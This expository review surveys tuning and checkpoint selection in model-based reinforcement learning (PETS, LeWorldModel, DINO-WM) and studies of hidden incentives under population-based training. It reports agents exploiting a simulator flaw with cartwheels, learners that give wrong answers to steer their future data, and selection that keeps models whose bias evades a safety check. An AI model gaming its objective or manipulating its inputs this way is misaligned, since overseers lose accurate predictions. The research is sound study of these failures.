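In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) score hyperparameters by the average return of the three most recent trials, citing the weak correlation between model fit and return. Averaging reduces the noise from individual trials, though all three come from the same run.

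They divided the settings of PETS into two groups. When they tuned one group, they left the other at the values that experts had chosen by hand. For HalfCheetah, the settings were:

| Group | Setting | Default | Range searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.04 |
| Model training | Weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) | 0.000075 | 0.0000001 to 0.1 |
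| Model training | Passes through the data per trial | 5 | 3 to 20 |
| Search | Steps planned ahead | 30 | 5 to 60 |
| Search | Sequences sampled per round | 500 | 200 to 700 |
| Search | Rounds | 5 | 3 to 8 |
| Search | Share of sequences kept | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.5 |
| Search | Smoothing between rounds | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

None of the model-training settings involves reward, and every version of the model trains on the same kind of likelihood loss. But tuning one group of settings at a time creates the situation in the robot example, because a model chosen to work with a fixed planner may compensate for that planner's weaknesses.

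Zhang and colleagues compared several tuning methods with roughly equal budgets. Random search drew 40 combinations of settings and ran each to the end. Hyperband started many combinations on short runs and gave longer runs to the most successful. Population-based training changed the settings during the run by regularly replacing the worst fifth of the agents with slightly altered copies of agents from the best fifth. Each copy inherited the better agent's network weights and settings and, in the main experiments, its recorded data. A variant with backtracking could also restore successful agents from earlier in the run.

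The benefit of tuning depended on the environment. In HalfCheetah, tuned agents earned about ten times the final return of agents with hand-chosen settings, and the model-training settings mattered more than the search settings. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, tuned agents earned 1.5 to 2 times as much, and the search settings mattered more. Tuning helped only a little on a pushing task, and all the tuning methods gave similar results on a reaching task. Tuning had a smaller effect on Daisy, a six-legged robot, than on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

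Most combinations of model-training settings tried by random search and Hyperband led to almost no return, whereas poor planner settings usually still allowed mediocre performance. Zhang and colleagues infer that an inaccurate model does more damage than a weak planner. Because the learning rates ranged over a factor of 4,000, much of the selection may have consisted of discarding models that had failed to learn.

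### The cartwheeling cheetah

Agents in HalfCheetah are meant to run, but some of the tuned agents learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and follow it directly with another. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the same experiments, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that chained cartwheels built up far more speed than running. The speed eventually exceeded what the MuJoCo simulator could compute, and the simulator reported an unstable simulation with infinite or very large values.

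The variant with backtracking did not find this gait when it tuned the search settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it replaced stumbling agents with ones that ran well, removing the behaviour from which cartwheels develop. All its agents learned a fast run instead, and most finished with a score of about 10,000.

The cartwheels are a clear case of optimisation finding a solution that the designers did not intend, but they are not in themselves evidence of a biased world model. Cartwheeling did produce high speeds in the simulator, and the reward was forward speed, so a planner using a perfectly accurate model of the simulator would also have chosen it. The flaw was in the simulator and in the choice of reward.

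### What produced the record scores

The record scores came from tuning the model-training settings. With population-based training of these settings, the top five agents averaged about 50,000 in HalfCheetah, while the learning curves for tuning the search settings stayed below about 25,000. The curves mark the simulator failures only for the model-training settings. Some agents apparently learned to roll with the default model-training settings too, so the gait did not require tuning them.

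The recorded data are a large part of the explanation. When an agent took over another's weights and settings but not its data, the average score of the top five fell by 75% for the model-training settings and by 25% for the search settings. A 75% fall from 50,000 leaves about 12,500, not far above what the fast runners earned. Copying the data lets later models in a successful line of agents learn from its record of how fast movement works. The comparison may overstate the value of that record, because an agent that keeps its old data after receiving new weights has to retrain a good model on experience from a bad planner, and this mismatch could itself be harmful.

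Copying was not necessary for a large improvement, though. The tenfold gain comes from new runs that Zhang and colleagues started with the best settings each method had found. On HalfCheetah, the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband did better than the changing schedules from population-based training. Each new agent inherited only its settings, with no weights or data from earlier runs, and some of the runs overflowed the simulator again. The simplest explanation is that the chosen settings made the networks learn better in general, which let the planner reach fast movement and record it.

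Measuring the accuracy of the record-setting models would test this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy only in a separate experiment. There they trained 40 agents on HalfCheetah, varying how many steps the agents planned ahead but not the model-training settings. On each agent's own latest 20 trials, the models of the five worst agents had a better likelihood than those of the five best. The worst agents kept falling over, so their models only had to predict the same few movements.

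The ranking changed on data from other agents. On recordings with low returns, the two groups of models were about equally accurate. On recordings with medium and high returns, errors grew enormously for the worst agents' models but not for the best agents' models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the successful agents' models generalise better to unseen data. That may be true, but these agents had also moved fast, so the recordings of fast movement were probably more familiar to their models.

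Changing the planner in this experiment led to large differences in the model's accuracy. These differences came only from the data, because every agent used the same likelihood loss and model-training settings. He and colleagues measured similarly uneven accuracy in MuZero, but here the loss included no reward or value. Lambert and colleagues had also found, in Cartpole, that a reward-independent loss did not make a model equally useful for every reward. They trained models while the agent kept the cart near the centre of its track, then used the same models to plan for other positions. Performance fell as the target moved away from the region with most of the data.

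None of these measurements shows the direction of the errors. An agent could have discovered the cartwheel because its model predicted too much speed from a stumble, or it could have done so by chance. Likelihood scores do not distinguish these explanations, but comparing predicted with actual speed just before an agent's first cartwheels would.

### Settings that worked only once

If the settings selected by return are useful in themselves, they should also help other agents. Zhang and colleagues found that the changing schedules did not transfer reliably even to new runs in the same environment, and that fixed settings did not transfer between environments. Most of the tuned settings still did better than the hand-chosen ones. The new runs lacked some of what had made the schedules successful, such as the weights and data that the original agents had inherited.

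Luck also inflates the winning score. Suppose 40 combinations of settings are equally good, with an average return of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000 between runs. The best of the 40 will score about 12,160 on average, but new runs with its settings will average 10,000. Short runs are an unreliable guide to long ones. For the model-training settings in HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between results after 33 and after 300 trials was 0.12, though only six combinations had completed both.

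Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured this overfitting in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They tuned agents on one set of random seeds, which determine the chance events in training, then tested the chosen settings on new seeds. Their agents have no world model, but the selection works in the same way. The table shows average scores on two simple control tasks, where lower is better. DEHB is an evolutionary relative of Hyperband, and PB2 is a form of population-based training.

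| Task and tuning method | One tuning seed: tuning runs | One tuning seed: new runs | Three tuning seeds: tuning runs | Three tuning seeds: new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DEHB | 71 | 341 | 76 | 381 |
| Acrobot, PB2 | 305 | 354 | 301 | 411 |
| Acrobot, random search | 78 | 137 | 88 | 99 |
| Pendulum, DEHB | 112 | 151 | 125 | 145 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 78 | 841 | 133 | 171 |
| Pendulum, random search | 89 | 168 | 151 | 159 |

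With one tuning seed, the settings that PB2 found for Pendulum scored more than ten times worse in new runs than in tuning. Using three seeds narrowed that gap considerably but did not help DEHB on Acrobot, and using five or ten often made the results worse. Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning and testing on separate seeds and reporting both sets.

Overfitting has a different effect when the developer keeps a trained model instead of its settings, because the saved checkpoint retains whatever was lucky about the original run, including any accidental model error that happened to suit the planner. A new run with the same settings loses these features.

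Some developers leave the tuning to another learning agent. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents AutoMBPO, which uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that adjusts an agent called MBPO while it learns. MBPO's world model is an ensemble trained with the same kind of likelihood loss as PETS, and its policy learns from a mixture of real and imagined experience. The controller sets the proportions of that mixture, the length of the imagined trajectories, and how often the model and the policy train. It receives the model's prediction error on validation data as an input, but its reward depends on MBPO's return.

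MBPO did better with the controller than with its original settings on every control task Lai and colleagues tested. The controller has limited direct influence on the model because each round of model training ends when the error on held-out data stops falling. It can change how often the model trains on new experience, but it cannot prolong a round to make the model fit its training data more closely. The other settings it adjusts influence the model indirectly, through the policy that collects the data.

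An experimenter could separate the effect of selection from that of the data by training many models on the same recordings, then selecting one group by the original return and another by the return with the rewards negated. If only the first group tended to overestimate progress towards the original goal, selection would have favoured biased models. If the groups differed only in where their errors were largest, selection would have favoured models with uneven accuracy.

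## LeWorldModel and DINO-WM: choosing checkpoints by planning success

PETS needs a reward function to plan, but LeWorldModel and DINO-WM do not. The user gives the planner an image of the desired outcome, and the planner searches for actions that lead there. Both models learn from recorded images and actions to predict the latent state of the next image, and neither loss includes a reward, a value or the planner's choices. As with PETS, a goal can influence the model only through the data or through a developer's choice among trained models. Several papers from 2026 compare prediction error with planning success on the same checkpoints, so they give some idea of which models developers would pick if they chose by planning success.

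### Two models and one planner

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large collection of images, as a frozen encoder. DINOv2 describes each small patch of an image with its own list of features. A transformer learns to predict the next image's patch features from recent features and actions, using a squared-error loss. The encoder cannot collapse because training never changes it.

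Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and the predictor together. The model has 15 million parameters and compresses each image into 192 numbers. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The first term compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the image that followed. On its own it would lead to collapse, which TD-MPC2 prevents with a stop-gradient on the target. LeWorldModel has no stop-gradient and penalises collapse directly with the second term, SIGReg. This term projects a batch of latent states $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. If the encoder gave every image the same latent state, the values along each direction would all be equal and the penalty would be large.

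Both agents plan with the cross-entropy method, the same kind of search as in PETS. The encoder turns the goal image into a latent state $z_g$, and the planner scores each sequence of actions by

$$\hat c=\|\hat z_H-z_g\|^2,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted latent state at the end of the sequence. LeWorldModel's planner samples 300 sequences per round and uses the best 30 to guide the next round. Each sequence covers 25 steps in the environment, and the agent carries out all of them before it plans again. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

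The predictor never receives the goal image, so it can't bias its predictions towards the planner's current goal. It could only have a fixed bias, such as overestimating how far a block slides to the right, which would make some goals look closer and others farther away. In HalfCheetah the reward always favours forward speed, so a fixed bias could push predictions towards the planner's goal every time.

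The recordings reflect goals, even though the loss does not. Maes and colleagues tested four tasks. In PushT, a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and the data come from 20,000 expert episodes. In TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a door, and the data come from a scripted policy that heads for the door and then for a target. In OGBench-Cube (Cube below), a robot arm moves a cube. In Reacher, a two-joint arm reaches for a target, and the data come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

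Zhou and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on their recordings without reward, then used each to plan towards goal images. DreamerV3 reached every goal in a simple maze but only 30% in PushT, compared with 90% for DINO-WM. TD-MPC2 reached no goals in any of the four tasks scored by success, which they attribute to poor latent states learned without reward. This fits the earlier argument that reward and value errors do much to shape TD-MPC2's encoder. However, TD-MPC2 is not designed to make distance between latent states a good measure of progress towards an image, so the planner may also have suited it badly.

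### How the developers chose

Planning success already influences the design of these models. Zhou and colleagues treat it as the main measure of a world model's quality and used it to compare DINOv2's patch features with three other pretrained encoders. They also measured the perceptual error of the predicted images, where lower is better. The table gives both scores for PushT and Wall, a navigation task with a door.

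| Encoder | Wall: image error | Wall: success | PushT: image error | PushT: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 0.008 | 34% | 0.045 | 42% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.002 | 12% | 0.063 | 20% |
| DINO, one feature list per image | 0.004 | 58% | 0.039 | 44% |
| DINOv2, one feature list per patch | 0.0016 | 96% | 0.007 | 90% |

The patch features did best on both image error and success rate, so Zhou and colleagues would have made the same final choice using either measure. Among the other three encoders, ResNet-18 had the lowest image error on Wall but also the worst success rate. The image error also depends on the decoder that turns each encoder's features back into pixels, so it is an imperfect measure of the predictor.

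Zhou and colleagues also used planning results to decide whether to include a loss term. Planning got worse when they let the image decoder's error train the predictor, so they left that term out. The final loss contains no goal, but its form depends partly on what helped the planner.

Maes and colleagues trained each LeWorldModel for ten epochs, or passes through the data, because in PushT this was enough to reach the best performance and match the published DINO-WM results. They also tested how the number of random directions in SIGReg affects downstream performance, found almost no effect, and concluded that $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs tuning. They recommend a bisection search for $\lambda$, but don't name a score for it in that passage. Prediction error would not work, because with $\lambda$ at zero the encoder can collapse and reduce the error to zero, so the search would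 favour the worst model.

The same difficulty arises whenever a model learns its own latent states, because an encoder that shrinks them also shrinks the prediction error. For PLDM, an earlier model with six loss weights to tune, Maes and colleagues ran a grid search over 256 configurations on PushT and kept the one that performed best on held-out data. Total losses computed with different weights aren't comparable, so they probably scored the configurations by planning success or a separate measure of accuracy. Developers of such models have a strong reason to choose loss weights and architectures using a score other than the training loss, and planning success is the obvious candidate.

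Checkpoints from a single training run are easier to compare by prediction error because the scale of the latent states changes less. Cheung and He (2026) write in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* that developers routinely choose checkpoints this way, though they don't count how many do. For example, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom whose training program saved the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

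In that reproduction, the validation loss was misleading. A normalisation layer's running statistics lagged behind the weights, which inflated the loss by a factor of up to 300. In one run, the program therefore saved the epoch at which the statistics happened to match the weights, which did not necessarily have the best model. Singh corrected the statistics without changing any weights.

These papers show that researchers can train a world model with a reward-free loss and still choose its encoder, loss terms and training length by how well the agent plans. There are too few papers here to show how common each practice is.

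### Lower error without more success

Lambert and colleagues found that the PETS model with the lowest prediction error may not achieve the highest return. Cheung and He tested whether the same happens when a model predicts its own latent states. They trained the published LeWorldModel checkpoints for five more epochs with three random seeds and measured planning success after each epoch of the PushT runs.

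To compare errors in physical units, they trained a small network to recover positions and angles from the latent states of real images. They then froze this network and applied it to predicted latent states. A second measure, the distance between predicted and actual latent states, showed the same overall pattern. The PushT results below are averages over the three seeds.

| Extra epochs | Change in prediction error | Success, all starts | Success, starts with little data |
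|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first extra epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. After that, the error kept falling in every run, but success barely changed. Across the fifteen later checkpoints, from five epochs and three seeds, the correlation between prediction error and success was −0.010.

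Cheung and He used the last column to check whether the task was too easy to show further improvement. That column covers starting positions where the block was in a part of the workspace with few recordings. Success there began at 80%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but it also stopped rising after the first epoch.

The near-zero correlation is only weak evidence that prediction error and planning success are unrelated. Even if the fifteen checkpoints were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The prediction errors also covered a narrow range. The data support only the more limited conclusion that small differences in prediction error are a poor guide to which of these checkpoints will plan better.

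In TwoRoom the mismatch was larger. Further training cut the error by 93%, while success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). The original model failed on roughly 15% of tasks, so there was some room for improvement. Each error reduction is relative to that environment's starting error, so the 93% in TwoRoom and the 32% in PushT are not directly comparable.

Cheung and He also tried an auxiliary loss that trained the encoder to represent the physical state. In TwoRoom, prediction error fell by 92% with this loss and by 93% with the same amount of ordinary training, so the improvement can't be credited to the auxiliary loss.

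Both prediction and planning were worse where the recordings were sparse, as one would expect. Cheung and He rebalanced the data, raising sparse regions' share of the training examples from 27% to 44%, but neither the block-position error nor the success rate in those regions changed detectably.

### How noisy a success rate is

Each evaluation in this study used 50 tasks. When Cheung and He evaluated the original checkpoints with three different seeds, success ranged from 84% to 96% in PushT, from 82% to 88% in TwoRoom, and from 58% to 84% in Cube. The Cube score varied by 26 points without any change to the model, while no intervention in the study changed average success by more than 4.9 points.

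As with the tuned settings of PETS, the top score is partly luck. If fifteen checkpoints each have a true success rate of 94% and each is tested on a separate set of 50 tasks, the best score will be at least 98% about 96% of the time. Fifty tasks are far too few to detect the 0.2-point difference between the first and fifth epochs in the table. Detecting it reliably would take about 165,000 independent tasks per checkpoint.

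Using the same tasks and random draws for every checkpoint reduces noise in the comparison, because easy and hard tasks then affect all scores alike. Cheung and He did this and recommend using several training and evaluation seeds. Even so, small differences in a model can change individual outcomes. When Singh repaired the normalisation statistics of a checkpoint that needed little correction, the validation loss changed by less than 2%, but seven of 50 planning episodes ended differently.

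### The least accurate model and the longest plans

A developer also has to decide which tasks to measure success on, and in the reproduction this decision would have reversed the choice of model. Singh compared three checkpoints on the same 50 TwoRoom episodes. The goal image showed the position 25 steps later in one test and 100 steps later in the others. A one-step error of 1 in the table means the model predicts no better than assuming that nothing moves.

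| Checkpoint | One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps ahead | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Published LeWorldModel | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Planning success rose with model accuracy for nearby goals, but for distant goals the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. The other two often overshot, and with 50 steps allowed, both finished farther from the goal on average than an agent taking random actions.

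The comparison cannot show that inaccuracy itself helped. The least accurate model used only the latest image as input, while the others used three, and the models also differed in how they processed actions and pixels. Singh trained each version with only one seed.

The definition of the goal affected planning success even more than the choice of model. The published LeWorldModel reached 84% of goals set 25 steps ahead. In the same episodes, it reached only 8% when the goal was the target that the data-collecting policy had been heading for, although the planner had three times as many steps.

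Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traces the long-range failures to the planner's score. That score is reliable only if latent distance grows with real distance. In the corrected model, the average latent distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.0 at 60 to 80 units, and 20.7 at 100 to 120 units. Beyond 150 units, it fell to 19.9. A plan that moves away from a distant goal can therefore get a better score. In the least accurate model, latent distance kept rising with real distance.

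Singh then changed how the planner scored plans, without retraining the model. Scoring plans by the distance between positions decoded from the latent states raised the corrected model's success on distant goals from 26% to 88%. Scoring them by a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images raised it to 98%. This estimate was higher for positions on opposite sides of the wall, which matters when the agent has to go through a door to reach the other side. On the published LeWorldModel, however, the decoded positions worked better, with 70% success compared with 34% for the learned estimate.

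These results explain most of the failures without assuming that the predictions were inaccurate. Singh also concludes that the most accurate model becomes the best long-range planner once the score is sound, but bases this on comparing the corrected model's results under the new scores with the least accurate model's 80% under the old one. Testing all the models with the same new score would show whether the conclusion holds.

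A developer who selected by long-range success with the original planner would keep the least accurate model because its latent space suits a flawed score. The robot in the PETS section similarly benefited from a model whose error made up for a planner that looked too few steps ahead. But that model overestimated the robot's progress, whereas the advantage here comes from how the encoder arranges positions. Selection can thus favour a model for a property that neither makes its predictions more accurate nor biases them towards a goal.

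### Errors that leave the ranking unchanged

A planner only has to compare plans, so it can choose well even when all its predictions are wrong. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* makes this precise for planners that minimise squared latent distance. For plan $k$, let $z_k$ be the latent state it really leads to and $\hat z_k$ the predicted one. The prediction error splits into a part $\bar r$ that all candidate plans share and a remainder $\delta_k$ that averages to zero across them:

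$$\hat z_k-z_k=\bar r+\delta_k.$$

The plan's true cost is $c_k=\|z_k-z_g\|^2$. Substituting the split into the planner's score gives the predicted cost:

$$\hat c_k=\|(z_k+\delta_k)-(z_g-\bar r)\|^2.$$

The shared error therefore has the same effect as moving the goal from $z_g$ to $z_g-\bar r$, while $\delta_k$ shifts each plan's outcome separately. A small move of the goal rarely changes which plan ends closest. The average squared prediction error, by contrast, counts the shared part in full:

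$$\frac1K\sum_k\|\hat z_k-z_k\|^2=\|\bar r\|^2+\frac1K\sum_k\|\delta_k\|^2.$$

Suppose the latent state is a single number, the goal is at 10, and plans A, B and C actually end at 2, 4 and 5. Model 1 predicts every outcome 3 too high. Model 2 predicts plan A correctly, plan B 1 too high and plan C 1 too low.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average squared error | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
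| True outcome | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| True cost | 64 | 36 | 25 | – | C |
| Model 1: predicted outcome | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | – |
| Model 1: predicted cost | 25 | 9 | 4 | – | C |
| Model 2: predicted outcome | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 | – |
| Model 2: predicted cost | 64 | 25 | 36 | – | B |

Model 2 has less than a thirteenth of Model 1's squared error but leads to a worse plan, so selecting by prediction error would choose Model 2 even though Model 1 does better on planning success. Model 1's error is the same for every plan, and it is harmless here only because it is small enough. If Model 1 predicted every outcome 6 too high, it would predict that plan B reaches the goal exactly, and the planner would choose plan B.

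The paper's name for the ranking-relevant part of the error is the decision-relevant residual. It is the largest mismatch between true and predicted costs that remains after the best possible rescaling and shift:

$$\mathrm{DRR}=\inf_{a>0,\,b}\ \max_k\big|a\hat c_k+b-c_k\big|.$$

Multiplying every predicted cost by a positive number or adding a constant cannot change the ranking, so this measure does not count either as error. The chosen plan's true cost can exceed the lowest one by at most twice the residual. In the example, Model 1's residual is about 0.86. Twice that is well below the gap of 11 between the two best plans, so Model 1 is certain to choose the best one. Model 2's residual of about 9.4 is too large to guarantee this.

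### How well ranking error predicts better choices

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* tests LeWorldModel on four tasks and DINO-WM on two. It briefly trains the published models further in three ways, which gives 18 combinations with three seeds each. Every version selected plans from the same fixed pools.

Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations on the development pools, which were used to set up the method, but the chosen plans improved detectably in only seven. In Cube, one way of training cut the error by 23% and changed the planner's choice in 80% of situations. The new choice was better in 13%, worse in 16%, and about the same in the rest.

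PushT with DINO-WM and Cube with LeWorldModel illustrate the role of ranking. Squared prediction error fell by 23% in both, but the ranking-relevant error fell by 19% in PushT and 3% in Cube. On separate test pools, training closed 57% of the gap to choosing with the true outcomes in PushT and 8% in Cube.

Across the 18 combinations, the reduction in ranking-relevant error on the development pools had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices on the test pools, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in ordinary squared error. The experiments used an averaged version of the residual that depends on how strongly true and predicted costs correlate within each situation.

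The difference between 0.82 and 0.61 is less certain than it looks, because the 18 combinations come from only six pairs of model and task and so are not independent. The preregistered measure was also a different one, the change in how often a model orders two plans correctly, and it reached 0.73. Still, all three results fit the mathematics, and prediction error was clearly informative too.

The remaining ranking error is most harmful when several plans are nearly tied, because the planner, like TD-MPC2's policy, tends to pick one the model overrates. If ten plans are equally good and their cost errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan's predicted cost is on average about 1.5 below its true cost.

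*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) reports a result that may reflect this. Across 16 PushT cases, the agent succeeded in 9 with 4 rounds of improvement per planning decision, 8 with 8 rounds and 7 with 12. In one case, more planning lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. Both lost successes came from the same starting scene, so this is an illustration more than a general finding.

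### What choosing by success would favour

An error shared by all candidate plans barely affects planning success, so a developer who selects checkpoints by planning success can keep a biased model. In the example, Model 1 makes every plan look closer to the goal than it is. If a hazard lay at 5, plan C would end on it, but a safety check that used Model 1 would predict 8 and miss the hazard. The developer would not learn of this error from the planner's good record of reaching goals.

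However, selecting checkpoints by planning success does not favour this bias. If a model underestimated every outcome by 3, the planner would still choose plan C and have the same success rate. Selection would favour an optimistic error only if the error improved the ranking of plans, as it did for the robot, whose model overestimated the effect of moving but not of standing still.

When success is flat or noisy, the choice is close to random. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* tests this directly by picking the best of three seeds on the development pools and evaluating it on the test pools. The chosen seed did better than a typical single checkpoint in 10 of the 18 combinations, with a median gain of 0.3% of the gap. The paper also finds that different seeds share most of their ranking errors, so there is little to gain from choosing among them. Averaging the standardised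 scores of all three checkpoints helped more often, in 16 of 18 combinations, with a median gain of 2.2%.

Choosing at random among trained models neither adds nor removes systematic bias. A search over hundreds of varied models and many test tasks could select much more strongly than a choice among three seeds.

None of these experiments tested whether models selected by success make biased predictions. Cheung and He tracked prediction error and success during training but did not select any checkpoint by success, and their main measure squares the errors, which removes their direction. The test with three seeds scored the chosen plans and did not measure the direction of the model's errors. The experiment suggested for PETS would test for this bias by selecting twice from the same models, with opposite goals. In PushT, the goals could lie to the right of the block for one selection and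 to the left for the other.

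## Population-based training of a short-sighted predictor

Some outer loops select repeatedly during training and copy the winners' parameters, instead of selecting one checkpoint at the end. Sometimes the learners' outputs also change the data they train on next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether such a loop can lead a predictor to give wrong answers that make its later task easier, although its own loss never rewards this.

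Their predictors have no planner and no reward. In the prediction test, the outer loop scores prediction error, just as the training loss does, but measures it later, after earlier answers have had their effect.

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own outputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads the driver to avoid the predicted crash. An incentive to cause a shift is present if doing so would improve performance. They call the incentive revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not.

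### How population-based training works

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which Zhang and colleagues also used to tune PETS. In Krueger and colleagues' version, all learners train for a fixed number of steps, called the interval. Before the next interval, the outer loop scores the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and makes small random changes to all the hyperparameters but not to the trained parameters.

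The score can differ from the loss used to train each learner. In machine translation, for instance, Jaderberg and colleagues scored learners by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" illustrates the method with two parameters, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, both starting at 0.9. The real score is $1.2-(\theta_0^2+\theta_1^2)$, so the best possible score is 1.2. One learner's training objective penalises only $\theta_0$, and the other's penalises only $\theta_1$. Each learner alone brings one parameter to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and ends with a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If a copy of the first learner receives a hyperparameter that also penalises $\theta_1$, further training can bring the score close to 1.2. Selection and copying can therefore improve the real score even though neither learner was originally trained on it.

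### A wrong answer that pays later

In the prediction test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. The difficulty of the first depends on a state $s$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y_1\sim\mathcal N(0,s\sigma^2),\qquad y_2\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad s_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\hat y_2>0.5\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both targets have a mean of zero, so the most accurate answer is always zero for both. But an answer above 0.5 for the second target sets the state to 0, and the first target is then exactly zero at the next step. A learner that keeps giving the same answers has these expected squared errors:

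| Answer for $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Error on $y_1$ | Error on $y_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | $\sigma^2$ | 1 | $1+\sigma^2$ |
| 0 and just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The wrong answer has the lower long-run error whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. With $\sigma^2=1$, for example, the totals are 2 and 1.25.

Ordinary training does not optimize for this gain, because the gradient does not include the answer's effect on the next state. At each step, the state is already fixed, and the gradient depends only on the current answer and the current target. The expected gradient for $\hat y_2$ is $2\hat y_2$, so training pushes the answer towards zero.

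Krueger and colleagues found that learners without an outer loop almost never moved away from the accurate answer. They then added population-based training as the outer loop, which tuned the learning rate and scored each learner by its loss on the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often settled on answers above 0.5. The published results are mostly plots, so an exact failure rate is hard to give.

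Larger populations and shorter intervals both made failure more common, as Krueger and colleagues had expected. A large population is more likely to contain a learner whose answer is above 0.5, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it. The outer loop also has to copy the learner before training pulls its answer back down. If each update moves an answer 2% of the way to the latest target, an answer of 0.6 falls below 0.5 after about ten updates on average. Selection every few steps can replace learners that have dropped below the threshold with copies of those still above it.

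### Where the credit goes

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) explains why ordinary training passes such a test. It considers a network whose answer to one question could make a later question easier. The easier question improves the later score, but the gradient from that score strengthens only the parts of the network that produced the later answer. Training penalizes the parts that produced the manipulative answer for their inaccuracy and doesn't reward them for making the later question easier. Other parts can benefit from the easier question without incurring that penalty, and Demski compares them to parasites. He allows that the same parts might happen to do both jobs, but expects this exception to be fragile.

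The argument is about which outputs are rewarded in training. Demski does not think it rules out a network that has acquired its own aims and gives accurate answers during training. It also allows for self-fulfilling predictions, in which an answer affects its own target. If publishing a forecast that a share price will rise makes it rise, and publishing a forecast that it will fall makes it fall, both forecasts are accurate, and a loss on the current answer favors neither.

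Demski's later post *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) contrasts two ways to turn feedback into improvement. A firm can promote or dismiss individual employees, or customers can choose between whole firms, so that everyone in a firm succeeds or fails together. A gradient resembles the first method because it assigns credit to each parameter for its part in each answer. Population-based training adds the second method by copying whole learners, including the part that gave an answer that scored worse at the time but made later success possible.

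A commenter on *Partial Agency* objected that evolutionary algorithms should favour parameters that help in later rounds, but then withdrew the argument. The objection fails if all members of the population learn from the same data, because they all benefit when one member makes that data easier. But in the tests by Krueger and colleagues, each learner has its own copy of the environment, so the learner that is penalised for the wrong answer also receives the benefit. The outer loop restores the hidden incentive only under this condition.

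The experiment addresses the same question as Demski's posts but did not grow out of them. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (2019), an earlier version of the work for the machine-learning conference ICLR, already describes a simple environment for testing whether an outer loop creates such incentives.

### A game against a past self

The second test replaces prediction with a choice between cooperating and defecting. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous action. The rewards are:

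| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0.

Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the inner loop trains the learner only on the reward for its current step. A learner trained this way should defect, and the researchers count that as passing. They want the learner to be short-sighted because changing future data can only improve future rewards, so a learner that optimizes only its current reward has no incentive to change that data.

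The learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. It is trained with REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when a high reward follows them. Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed the test by defecting. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 under population-based training. The learners often cooperated when the population was large and the interval between population updates was short.

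### Two explanations and their controls

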